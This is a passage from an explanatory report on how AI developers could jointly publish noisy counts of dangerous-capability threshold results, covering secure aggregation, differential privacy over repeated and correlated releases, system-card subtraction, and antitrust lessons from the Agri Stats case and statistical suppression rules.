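With six developers, only noise from −6 to 6 matters, because readers treat a noisy count below 0 as 0 and one above 6 as 6. That leaves 13 possible noise values, so 12 comparisons are enough. The developers would have to apply the same limits to the noisy count before revealing it, because an unadjusted result of −6 could come only from a true count of 0.

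Colluders can't subtract noise they don't know, so the variance stays at V however many there are, provided that the protocol is secure against them. But the comparisons, like the "at least k" thresholds, require general secure multiparty computation, and the classic protocol for that tolerates only two colluders among six developers. Other protocols, whose security relies on hard mathematical problems, can tolerate five, but any one developer can then stop the computation. Beimel and colleagues cite a 2006 protocol by Dwork and others that was designed specifically to generate shares of noise and avoids some of the overhead of general methods.

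This approach is usually impractical on phones. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected general protocols based on secret sharing because each phone would have to send a share of its whole list to many other phones. Six companies with one answer each wouldn't have that problem, but they might have more trouble convincing their lawyers, because secret comparisons are much harder to explain than the masks used in Boston.

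### Prio: a few servers in place of the crowd

A system called Prio avoids most of the communication between contributors. Each phone sends shares of its data to two or more servers, much as in the Boston arrangement, but the servers also check the data. Talwar (2022), in *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data*, explains that the data stay private if at least one server is honest. The total is reliable only if all the servers are honest.

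Each phone also sends a proof that its data are valid, which the servers can check without seeing the data. The masking protocol has no such check. Bonawitz and colleagues warn that a phone could double its values without being noticed, and say that proofs of validity would have used more resources than the rest of their protocol. In a pool of six developers, one that wanted the industry to look safer could enter −1 instead of 0 or 1. With proofs, the servers would reject that entry, even though the total would still look plausible. They would accept a false 0, because the proof shows only that the entry is 0 or 1, not that it is true.

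Talwar and colleagues at Apple propose a system that builds on Prio. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, based its draft Distributed Aggregation Protocol on the same approach. A common standard would let AI developers use software that outside experts had already examined, instead of commissioning their own.

Prio's servers could also add the noise. If there are two servers and each adds a whole geometric draw, the variance doubles, but a developer keeps its full protection even if the other five developers collude with one server. The doubling follows from the n/(n − c) formula, with n = 2 servers and c = 1 dishonest server. The table compares the methods for six developers at ε = 1.

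| Who adds the noise | Colluding developers tolerated | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer flips its own answer | 5 | 2.35 |
| Everyone adds a share, sized for 1 colluder | 1 | 1.49 |
| Everyone adds a share, sized for 5 colluders | 5 | 3.32 |
| Two servers each add a whole draw | 5, plus one server | 1.92 |
| Joint noise that nobody knows | 2 to 5, depending on the protocol | 1.36 |

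Noise shares sized for one colluder are probably enough for developers that trust a contract to stop their rivals from sharing noise. For developers that don't trust a contract, two independent servers would protect them better than the shares, with a smaller error than flipping their own answers. The joint method is the most accurate, but it reduces the error by less than a third compared with the two servers. That may not justify a protocol that few participants would understand.

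### One dropout among six

Phones often drop out, but a large pool barely changes when they do. If each of 1,000 phones has a 5% chance of dropping out, about 50 will, far fewer than the 449 that the masking protocol could tolerate in the earlier example.

With six developers, the rule 2t > n + c allows two dropouts if one developer colludes, one dropout if two or three collude, and none if four or five collude. If each developer had a 5% chance of dropping out, a protocol that needed all six would fail 26% of the time, and one that could tolerate one dropout would fail 3% of the time.

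Part of this trade-off is unavoidable even with an honest server. If k participants can finish the computation without the others, then k colluders can also remove the masks. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a scheme for N users that withstands T colluders even if up to N − T − 1 users drop out during unmasking. With six developers, the scheme tolerates at most five colluders and dropouts combined.

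When a developer drops out, its share of the noise is also lost. If the six developers had sized their shares for ε = 1 and no colluders, losing one share would raise ε to about 1.17. Losing one share among 1,000 would raise it only to about 1.001. Kairouz and colleagues note that the server can add the missing noise before publishing the result, but this protects only against outside readers, because the server knows what it added. The developers could instead make their shares larger from the start, using 1.5 times the variance to allow for one colluder and one dropout. With Prio or joint noise, a dropout does not reduce the noise.

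No method can replace the missing answer. If four of the five remaining models crossed the threshold, the count for all six could be 4 or 5, and that uncertainty is about as large as the noise. Each remaining developer's result is also hidden among fewer others. Stevens, Near and Skalka (2022), in *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation*, divide millions of phones into small groups to save communication, and add an extra layer of secret sharing because each group's sum would reveal too much. Six developers are a group of that size, but they want to publish their sum.

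Companies are easier to follow up with than phones, and a session could stay open, as in Boston, long enough for all six developers to answer. That would deal with technical failures and missed deadlines, but not with a developer that withdrew on purpose.

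## A quarterly capability index: correlated and repeated results

A single count goes out of date quickly, and officials would probably prefer a regular series that showed whether a dangerous capability was spreading. Suppose the same six invented developers publish three noisy counts every quarter. Each is a count of the developers whose newest model, released or not, has crossed the threshold in one risk area: biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy (acting for long periods without human control). The developers generate the noise jointly, so nobody knows it.

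A quarterly series of counts is harder to protect than a single count because a developer's answers rarely change from one quarter to the next, and different developers' answers tend to change together.

### Twelve counts a year

The privacy losses of separate releases add up. If the noise in each count is independent, the probability of a series of published numbers is the product of their probabilities. Changing one developer's data changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change the probability of a series of twelve by a factor of up to e^(12ε). Twelve counts at ε = 1 therefore have a total ε of 12, which allows a factor of about 163,000.

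That ratio applies to an attacker with the best possible luck. To see what a typical attacker would learn, suppose a rival knows the other five developers' answers and thinks that A has crossed either all three thresholds or none of them throughout the year. Each published count points to the correct answer with probability 73%, as in the single-count case. If the rival goes with the majority of the year's twelve counts and breaks ties at random, it will be right 95% of the time. If it uses only the four quarterly counts for a single risk area, it will be right 82% of the time, rising to 95% with three years of those counts.

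This works because a developer that has crossed a threshold usually stays across it, since its next model is rarely less capable. Ordinary readers benefit in the same way. If the true count stays at 4 all year, the average of the four published numbers has a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 1.36. The developers can't let readers average out the noise without letting attackers do the same.

Alternatively, the developers could fix the total for the year at ε = 1 and give each count an ε of 1/12. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 17, on a count that runs from 0 to 6. Readers who rounded impossible numbers to the nearest possible count would read a true count of 4 as "0" 37% of the time and as "6" 44% of the time.

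The looser form of differential privacy, with its small failure probability δ, has a more generous rule for adding up losses. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, give it for k releases that each satisfy ε without any failure probability:

total ε = ε√(2k · ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows with the square root of k, which helps in a long series. But with δ at one in a million, the formula gives a total ε of about 1.6 for twelve releases at ε = 1/12, which is worse than the 1 from simple addition. At that δ, the formula can't improve on simple addition with fewer than 28 releases.

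Publishing less helps much more. The table holds the yearly total at ε = 1.

| What the developers publish | ε per count | Standard deviation | Count is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three areas, every quarter | 1/12 | 17.0 | 4% |
| One area, every quarter | 1/4 | 5.6 | 12% |
| Three areas, once a year | 1/3 | 4.2 | 17% |
| One area, once a year | 1 | 1.36 | 46% |

Even the last row understates the privacy loss, which keeps accumulating from year to year. If A crossed the cyberattack threshold in 2027 and stays across it, the counts for 2028 and 2029 are further evidence of the same fact, and by the end of 2031 the total ε is 5. The developers would have to limit the total ε for the whole life of the index, or accept that old results gradually become known. The second option may be tolerable, since a threshold result is much less commercially sensitive after a few years.

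### Reusing old noise

Fresh noise can be averaged away, so one remedy is to draw the noise once and reuse it every quarter. If the noise for cyberattacks is −1 and the true counts for the year are 3, 3, 4 and 4, the developers publish 2, 2, 3 and 3. Averaging those numbers doesn't remove the −1.

But the increase in the third quarter is exact, so every reader learns that the number of developers across the threshold rose by one. If only A released a new model that quarter, every reader also knows that it was A. No finite ε bounds this disclosure, because a rise of one is certain if A crossed the threshold and impossible if nobody did.

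Phone and browser software faces the same problem. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes "averaging attacks", in which someone estimates a user's true value from many randomised versions of it. It also describes a defence called memoization, in which the user's device stores one randomised answer and sends it every time. Google's RAPPOR system uses memoization, but according to *RAPPOR* (2014), the defence is fully effective only if the true value never changes or changes in an uncorrelated way. Threshold results meet neither condition, because they change, nearly always in the same direction. If each of the six developers stored one randomised answer for "no" and another for "yes", their total could change only when some developer's true answer had changed. RAPPOR randomises the stored answer again before each report, which makes such changes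 harder to detect but adds more noise.

Official statistics about businesses use permanent noise too. The US Quarterly Workforce Indicators multiply each employer's figures by a random factor near 1 but never exactly 1, so no employer's true figure enters the tables. According to *Total Error and Variability Measures for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (2020), the factor stays the same in every quarter. Without further protection, a published cell containing a single employer would reveal that employer's exact growth rate, because dividing one quarter's figure by the previous quarter's cancels the factor. That may be acceptable for payrolls, but when results are reported against a capability threshold, the change is the most sensitive fact.

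Diffix, a system for answering questions about a private database, used a more elaborate scheme that also failed. It added "sticky" noise that depended on the data. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed how to infer private attributes from the noise in samples of its answers.

### Publishing a running total

Continual counting makes better use of the fact that answers rarely change. Each quarter, the developers count only the models that have newly crossed a threshold, add noise to that number, and publish the running total. Each crossing then enters one quarterly figure instead of every later count, so each figure needs less noise, but the noise accumulates in the running total over the year.

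For longer series, the classic method is a binary tree. The developers compute noisy totals for single quarters, half-years, years and so on, then add as few of them as possible to get each running total. The running total through the third quarter, for example, is the total for the first half-year plus the total for the third quarter. In a series of 32 quarters, each crossing counts toward only six of these noisy totals, and no running total needs more than five of them.

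Both methods are special cases of a general one. Let x be the list of new crossings and T the matrix that turns it into running totals, with ones on and below the diagonal. Choose two matrices with LR = T and publish

L(Rx + z),

where z is Laplace noise whose scale is the largest column sum of R, ignoring signs, divided by ε. The matrix R determines which totals receive noise, and L combines them. Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, searched numerically for good pairs of matrices. For long series, their method reduces the maximum squared error by a factor of about 25 compared with the original binary tree.

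The next table uses their results to give the standard deviation in the worst quarter for one risk area, with a total ε of 1 for the whole series.

| Method | 4 quarters | 32 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noisy counts | 5.7 | 45 |
| Noisy changes, added up | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Optimised matrices | 2.6 | 4.9 |

For a one-year series, adding up the noisy changes is almost as good as the optimised method and much easier to explain to a lawyer. Over eight years the optimised method is clearly better, but its error of 4.9 still covers most of the scale. Future improvements will probably be modest, because *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) proves that, for the largest error in the series, no method can improve on the tree by more than a constant factor.

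These figures also assume a weak unit of privacy, with enough noise to hide whether one crossing happened. Hiding its date as well can double the noise, because moving A's crossing from the first quarter to the third changes two entries in the list. With three risk areas and a yearly total of ε = 1, the optimised method has a standard deviation of 7.7, or up to 15.5 if it also hides the dates, compared with 17 for twelve separate counts.

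Erlingsson and colleagues designed a version for phones that report to an untrusted central server. Each phone picks one of its changes and one level of the tree at random, then sends randomised answers about that change. The error depends on how many times a phone's value can change, and only slightly on the number of reporting periods. *Randomize the Future* (2021) improved this so that the error grows with the square root of the number of changes. Neither method suits a pool of six developers, because with four quarters, one possible change and ε = 1, the server has to multiply each answer by about 12 to correct for the random choices. One developer's randomised answer could therefore move the estimate by about 12, twice the number of developers in the pool.

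### When all six results move together

The calculations so far assumed that an attacker needs to know other developers' answers to learn A's. If the answers are strongly correlated, the attacker may not need to know any.

Developers have similar computing power, hire from the same group of researchers and copy one another's methods, so their models may well cross a threshold within a few months of each other. In the extreme case, all six answers are always the same and the true count is either 0 or 6. Changing one answer can change the likelihood of a published count by a factor of up to e^ε, so changing all six can change it by up to e^(6ε), or about 400 at ε = 1. An outsider who knows no developer's result and initially considers 0 and 6 equally likely can see one noisy count and guess every developer's answer correctly 97.5% of the time. When the answers were independent, even a rival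 who knew five of them guessed the sixth correctly only 73% of the time.

This is called group privacy. A guarantee of ε for one contributor becomes kε for a group of k. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, give the example of Athena, whose data always match her identical twin's. Because the twins' data change together, a guarantee of ε limits what someone can infer about Athena only to 2ε. With n clones, the limit is nε. They also prove that when data are positively correlated, adding Laplace noise to a sum protects against such inferences no better than any other mechanism with the same ε. The developers could therefore face this worst case even with a standard choice of noise.

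For weaker correlations, Ghosh and Kleinberg measure how much each person's data influence each other person's. If the total influence on any one person is at most 1 − d, the limit on inference is 2ε/d. This limit is useful for a large population of loosely connected people. With six developers, the limit is already at most 6ε, so the formula helps only if d is above one-third.

In a less extreme and perhaps more realistic example, a hidden industry trend is equally likely to be yes or no, and each developer's answer independently matches it with probability 90%. At ε = 1, a published count of 6 or more is about 21 times as likely if A crossed as if it didn't, compared with 2.7 times if the developers' answers were independent of one another.

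### The "no free lunch" argument

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala generalised this problem in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). They argued that no method that produces useful statistics can always protect everyone's secrets, whatever an attacker might believe about how the data arose.

A capability index is useful only if readers can usually tell "nobody has crossed" from "everybody has crossed". An attacker who is certain that one of those two is true can then usually learn A's answer from the index. The more reliably the index distinguishes the two cases, the more it reveals to this attacker about A, so no choice of noise can keep the index useful and also hide A's answer. Any promise to limit inferences must therefore include an assumption about which correlations are plausible.

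Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed a framework called Pufferfish, which makes that assumption explicit. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains, its users specify a set of secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker mustn't be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of plausible data distributions. For the index, one pair would be "A crossed" and "A did not cross". A mechanism M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every distribution θ in Θ, every pair of secrets s and s′ that can occur under θ, and every output w,

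e^−ε ≤ P(M(X) = w | s, θ) / P(M(X) = w | s′, θ) ≤ e^ε.

In ordinary differential privacy, only the noise is random. Here the data X are random too, so the ratio also reflects anything that can be inferred about the other five from A's answer.

The noise then depends on what the developers put in Θ. At ε = 1, if Θ contains only independent answers, the usual standard deviation of 1.36 is enough. Adding the 90% trend to Θ raises it to about 5.8, and adding the possibility that all six answers are identical raises it to 8.5. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) notes that ordinary differential privacy can handle correlated groups by treating each group as a single entry, but that the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows. Pufferfish can add less noise when the correlation is partial, but in a pool of six the noise is still nearly as wide as the whole scale. If the true correlation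 is stronger than anything in Θ, the privacy guarantee doesn't hold.

### What differential privacy promises

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is a failure of differential privacy. Mittal, Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty argued in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* that the definition implicitly assumes independent records. In experiments with data from the location-sharing service Gowalla, they inferred users' locations from differentially private answers by exploiting friendships between users.

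Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that the method makes no such assumption. He said it conceals data that comes *from* each person, but not data *about* them. If A's secret can be worked out from other developers' data, A's own contribution didn't disclose it. Mittal answered that such dependence is normal in social and genetic data, and that engineers who apply differential privacy without considering it may give users less protection than they expect.

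*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the disagreement to a confusion between association and causation. In its example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's status is evidence about Ada's, so the survey's result is associated with Ada's status through both her data point and his. But if an experimenter changed only the data point that Ada submitted, Byron's would stay the same, and the probability of any result would change by at most a factor of e^ε. Differential privacy guarantees this limit without any assumption about how the data are related.

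Changing Ada's actual status, by contrast, could affect both data points and so have up to twice the effect. The same could happen in the index if B built its model on A's, because A's capabilities would then affect the count through both companies' answers.

We can check the causal reading with the six developers. The table gives an outsider's probability of correctly guessing A's answer from one noisy count at ε = 1, first with A in the pool and then with only the other five. The outsider knows none of the answers beforehand.

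| How the answers are related | A takes part | A stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 62% | 50% |
| Each follows the industry trend 90% of the time | 87% | 84% |
| All six always identical | 97.5% | 96.4% |

Correlation greatly increases what the outsider learns, but very little of the increase comes from A's participation. If A stayed out, the outsider's guess would fall only from 87% to 84%.

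Several other researchers have defended this way of accounting for privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, responded to a study that had predicted voters' ethnicity from protected US census data. They wrote that because medical research shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The research didn't violate his privacy, and calling it a violation would make all science a privacy attack. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a similar objection to comparing what an attacker believes before and after a release, because that comparison treats general knowledge as a breach.

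They seem right about what the definition promises, and a capability index is supposed to reveal common trends. But the comparison with staying out works less well for six companies than for a census. A census goes ahead whether or not Mr S fills in his form. If one of six developers refused to join, the other five might well abandon the index. A's alternative to joining would then be no index at all, and an outsider's chance of guessing its answer would be 50% instead of 84%. A therefore has reason to care about the whole inference, including the part that comes from its rivals' data. McSherry's distinction is still useful to A's lawyers, because it separates what the company would disclose from what outsiders would have worked out anyway.

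### Protecting a trial or a developer

An index could also report how often the models succeed at a dangerous task. Suppose each of six developers runs the same test 2,000 times and the pool publishes the success rate for all 12,000 trials. If the unit of privacy is one trial, changing one trial alters the number of successes by at most 1. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.36 successes, or about 0.01 percentage points of the pooled rate. A developer could truthfully advertise an index with ε = 1 and almost perfect accuracy.

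That guarantee barely protects the developer. Suppose A's model succeeds 1,240 times and the other five models succeed 4,310 times in total. The true sum is 5,550, and with noise of +2 the pool publishes 5,552. Anyone who knows the other five totals can subtract 4,310 to get 1,242, which gives A's model a success rate of 62.1%, compared with the true rate of 62.0%. At ε = 1, this method gives A's total to within two successes 93% of the time.

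The gap arises because all 2,000 of A's trials could change together. Under group privacy, a trial-level ε of 1 therefore becomes a developer-level ε of 2,000, which is too large to protect A in practice. To protect the whole developer at ε = 1, the pool would need an ε of 1/2,000 for each trial. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 2,830 successes, or 24 percentage points of the pooled rate. Running more trials doesn't help, because the noise in the pooled rate is proportional to each developer's share of the data.

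Trial-level protection is still useful when the trials involve people. In an uplift study, where volunteers attempt a task with a model's help, it can hide how one volunteer performed. The volunteers and the company have different interests, and a single ε can't describe the protection for both.

Protecting one model is an intermediate choice that could easily mislead. If every developer tests a new model each quarter, each model enters three counts. The index's operators could give each count an ε of 1/3 and advertise ε = 1 per model. But a developer contributes four models a year, so its total ε for the year is 4. Before a developer joins, its lawyers should ask what unit the guarantee protects and how many of those units the company will contribute over the life of the index.

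### Subtracting the system cards

Many developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. If the card reports whether the model crossed a threshold, outsiders can subtract that result from the index.

Suppose that A, B, D and F have crossed the cyberattack threshold and C and E have not, as in the single-count example. A, B, D and E release their models with system cards reporting that A, B and D crossed the threshold and E did not. C and F keep their models internal. A reader can subtract the three disclosed crossings from each published count to get a count for C and F alone. The table shows how often the reader would guess F's answer correctly if each undisclosed answer initially seemed equally likely to be yes or no.

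| System cards published | From an exact count | From one noisy count at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 62% |
| A, B, D and E | 75% | 66% |
| A, B, C, D and E | 100% | 73% |

Noise clearly helps here, but the effects of repetition and subtraction combine. If nobody's answer changes during the year, four quarterly counts raise the 66% figure to 72% and the 73% figure to 82%.

F can't control this. Its protection declines when E publishes a card, which may happen long after the index appears. The first-quarter count remains available, so if C releases its model in the autumn and reports what it could do in March, readers can subtract C's answer from that count. Developers couldn't reasonably promise to stop publishing safety results to protect a statistic, and California's transparency law would prevent some of them from keeping such a promise. Leaving public answers out of the count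 wouldn't help either, because the noise has to hide one answer however many others there are.

Readers can also learn from public documents how different counts are related. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* gives the example of a company that publishes a noisy count of employees at each of m salary levels. Each person is at only one level, so the privacy losses don't add up as they do in the index. But the company had already revealed the exact differences between the levels, for instance that level 2 had ten more people than level 1, so every noisy count can be turned into another estimate of the number at level 1. With 100 levels and ε = 1, the average of those estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so rounding it almost always gives the exact number. Someone who knows everyone's salary except Alice's can then work out hers.

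System cards could supply the same kind of link. If each developer states in its card that its new model is in the same risk category as the last one, readers know that the quarterly counts all measure the same number, so averaging them is valid.

According to the source of the salary example, the inference would work equally well if the company left Alice out of the noisy counts, because the earlier release had already tied her salary to everyone else's. Likewise, much of what outsiders could learn about F from its rivals' cards and a common trend doesn't depend on F's contribution. In the final subtraction, however, five answers are known and independent of F's, so everything the reader learns comes from F's own contribution, and ε limits this only if the developers have counted every quarter and every risk area.

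## Agri Stats and antitrust limits on pooling company data

Competitors who can work out one another's figures from a pooled statistic may have an antitrust problem as well as a privacy problem. Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, collected data from nearly all the large US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent them reports with most of the names removed. In September 2023 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its reports helped processors raise prices and limit production.

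### How processors read the reports

According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems, audited it and converted it to common measures. Its weekly sales reports usually covered the previous week. They showed a processor its own price, the industry average, the top-quartile price and its own rank for products as specific as marinated drumsticks in jumbo tray packs. Agri Stats refused to sell these reports to grocery stores and restaurants.

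Some averages covered only two processors. The reports also gave the recipient's sales and the industry's sales, so a recipient that was one of the two could calculate its rival's average price by subtraction. As an invented example, suppose the recipient sold 200,000 of the industry's 1 million pounds at $1.50 a pound, and the average price was $1.70. The industry took in $1.7 million, including the recipient's $300,000. The rival therefore sold 800,000 pounds for $1.4 million, or $1.75 a pound.

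Other reports gave separate figures for each plant, under a number instead of a name. According to the complaint, many processors worked out which plant was which, helped by a list of contributing plants at the front of each report. An unusual product could identify a plant. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that he could then find the same plant in other reports, because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places. Tyson held regular meetings for its "naming process", and a Butterball employee boasted of identifying the companies in one ranking "with 100% certainty".

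Some of the alleged harm didn't require identifying individual companies. A weekly freezer report gave only the industry's total stocks of various cuts of chicken, and secure aggregation would have produced the same totals. After a 2011 report showed six weeks of falling stocks, the chief executive of Mountaire Farms told his staff to raise prices.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped taking part. His estimates were never tested at trial. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) quotes Reuters reporting that Agri Stats' president said the reports had helped producers expand output and cut costs. The company's lead lawyer, Justin Bernick, said in Western Ag Network's *Agri Stats Reaches Landmark Settlements in Chicken, Pork and Turkey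 Cases* that the service had also benefited consumers and that the company would have won in court. Both sides could be partly right, because a processor can use the same report to cut waste and to find where it can charge more.

### The 2026 settlement

The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement on 7 May 2026, shortly before trial was due to begin. Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing. A news search found no report of final court approval, but a court order requires the company to follow the terms in the meantime.

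The settlement ends the sales reports and bans lists of participants, rankings and most figures for individual companies or plants. Data must be at least 45 days old on average. In reports covering at least half of US sales in a segment, each total or average must combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70%. Agri Stats must also sell most of its reports to any US buyer. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) called the settlement "a slap on the wrist".

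Antitrust agencies usually treat information exchange as evidence of some other illegal agreement, such as price fixing. In Agri Stats, the alleged harm came from the exchange itself, which WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) describes as a rare theory for the agencies to pursue. AI developers therefore can't assume that a pool is legally safe just because they have made no other agreement.

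In explaining the settlement, the department said that an exchange is riskier when the information is competitively sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable. It warned that even averages and anonymized data can harm competition. A count of threshold results contains no prices and little detail, which lowers the risk. But officials would want someone to check the developers' results, and checking them would add risk because the department considers an exchange more dangerous when competitors trust its accuracy.

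### The former safety zone

Until 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a "safety zone" for health-care providers, under which they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages that met certain conditions. Lawyers in other industries used the same conditions as a guide when companies planned to exchange data. An exchange outside the zone wasn't automatically illegal.

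The table compares those conditions with a pool of six AI developers.

| Condition | Six AI developers |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Met if a university or trade group runs it |
| Data are at least three months old | Met if the developers delay publication |
| At least five contributors to each statistic | Met, with one to spare |
| No contributor supplies more than 25% of a statistic | Met for an average of scores, but probably not for incidents |
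| Recipients can't identify any contributor's figures | Not met by some exact counts |

It is unclear whether developers who ran a cryptographic protocol among themselves would have met the first condition, because no outsider would manage the survey. The developers would, however, see less of one another's data than many outside managers would.

Waiting three months to share the results would make them less useful as a warning and might not make them much less sensitive. The Justice Department notes that prices several months old can still be current if companies renew their contracts only once a year. Similarly, a developer that crossed a capability threshold in March is probably still above it in June.

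The 25% limit is easy to meet when each developer contributes one score, but incident counts could be far more uneven, so one developer might exceed it. Meeting the numerical limits doesn't guarantee anonymity. A count showing that all the developers scored above a threshold would meet every limit and still reveal that each one did.

The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023 because it considered them outdated and too permissive about information sharing. The FTC withdrew them in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

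The agencies have since begun work on replacement guidelines. The FTC asked the public which technologies and business models need guidance, giving information and data sharing as an example, with comments due by 24 April 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank, argued in *Comments for the Record* that the Agri Stats settlement showed the need for guidance on information sharing. The settlement's limits give some indication of what the Justice Department will accept, but they bind only Agri Stats and were written for an industry with a particular history.

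### When statistical agencies withhold a figure

National statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish totals for industries with few companies. They often use three kinds of rule to decide when to withhold a figure:

- A minimum-count rule requires a certain number of contributors, often at least three.
- A dominance rule withholds a total if the largest few contributors supply too much of it, for example if the top two supply more than 85%.
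- A p-percent rule withholds a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent.

Suppose six developers report 100 incidents in total. A has 60, B has 30, and C, D, E and F share the remaining 10. B can subtract its own 30 from the total and conclude that A has at most 70. That is 16.7% above A's true figure because it includes the 10 incidents at the other four developers.

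The p-percent rule generalises this subtraction. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds the total when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁.

The rule is based on the second-largest contributor because it can subtract the most from the total. If C had 4 incidents, it could conclude only that A had at most 96.

The next table applies several rules to these 100 incidents. One is the settlement's stricter test for new product categories in the price reports of Express Markets, an Agri Stats subsidiary.

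| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Publish |
| Top two supply no more than 85% | Withhold, because they supply 90% |
| p-percent rule with p = 10 | Publish |
| p-percent rule with p = 20 | Withhold |
| Agri Stats: at least three, none above 70% | Publish |
| Express Markets: at least five, none above 50% | Withhold |
| Former safety zone: at least five, none above 25% | Outside the zone |

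Agencies may have to withhold other figures too. If a table gives 50 cyber incidents, 30 autonomy incidents and a total of 100, readers can subtract to find that the withheld number of biological incidents is 20. The agency has to remove a second figure to prevent this, which makes the table less useful.

Knowing the value of p can reveal information. If B knows that the pool uses p = 10, it can infer from the total's publication that the other four developers have at least a tenth as many incidents as A. Those four and A have 70 between them, so A can have at most 63 (70/1.1, rounded down). Agencies can keep p secret to prevent this, but developers running a shared protocol would probably all have to know it.

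The dominance and p-percent rules would also require general secure multiparty computation, because finding the largest contributors means comparing secret numbers, while a minimum-count rule needs only addition.

These rules work poorly for yes-or-no answers because agencies designed them for amounts such as sales. If all six developers cross a threshold, each contributes 1 to a total of 6. The top two supply only a third of the total, and under the p-percent rule, B's estimate of A's answer could be too high by 4. But B knows that nobody can contribute more than 1, so a published total of 6 reveals every developer's answer. At p = 10, the rule would block publication of a count of 1 or 2 but allow a 5 or 6.

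### Suppression compared with differential privacy

Suppression keeps the published figures exact, but the p-percent rule limits only what one contributor can calculate from the total and its own data. If C, D, E and F later publish their incident counts or collude with B, B can subtract those counts too and learn that A had exactly 60. The rule would still have allowed publication of the total.

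Differential privacy covers both situations. Suppose the developers agree to cap each contribution at 60 incidents and publish the total with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If B knows the other four figures and thinks A is equally likely to have had 50 or 60 incidents, the published total can raise B's confidence in either number from 50% to at most 54%. But the noise has an average size of 60 on a true total of 100, so officials would learn very little about the true number.

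Neither method is satisfactory for incident data from six developers. If the developers mainly worry that a rival will subtract its own figure from the total, a strict suppression rule may be enough, and officials would get exact totals whenever the data passed the rule. If they also worry about leaks, later disclosures or collusion, suppression gives them no guarantee. For a threshold count, geometric noise is better than any of the suppression rules because it also protects unanimous answers.

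### Antitrust and AI safety work

Many kinds of safety collaboration are probably legal already. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that US courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. He expects most joint testing and incident sharing to pass that test if challenged.

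He argues that uncertainty can still deter companies from lawful sharing, because an investigation is costly even for a company that wins. His evidence is limited. He cites Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance, but companies have reason to ask for legal protection whether or not they need it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement the same year, so antitrust law hasn't stopped all collaboration. It may have discouraged the sharing of unreleased results more, because they are more commercially sensitive.

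Felstead sees the greatest legal risk in agreements to pause development, because they restrict output. He discusses a proposal in which developers would hire the same auditor and promise to pause if another developer's model failed an evaluation. A pool that published a count and let each developer decide what to do would be much easier to defend than one that required all developers to pause when the count reached 3.

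Even without such a promise, the safety benefit and the antitrust concern may come from the same effect. If the leading developer learns that no rival has crossed a threshold, it may decide to test for three more months before release. Safety officials would welcome the delay, but an antitrust lawyer could call it weaker competition.

That tension was at the centre of a public dispute in autumn 2026. AI companies asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A private plaintiff had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination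 could become an antitrust*).

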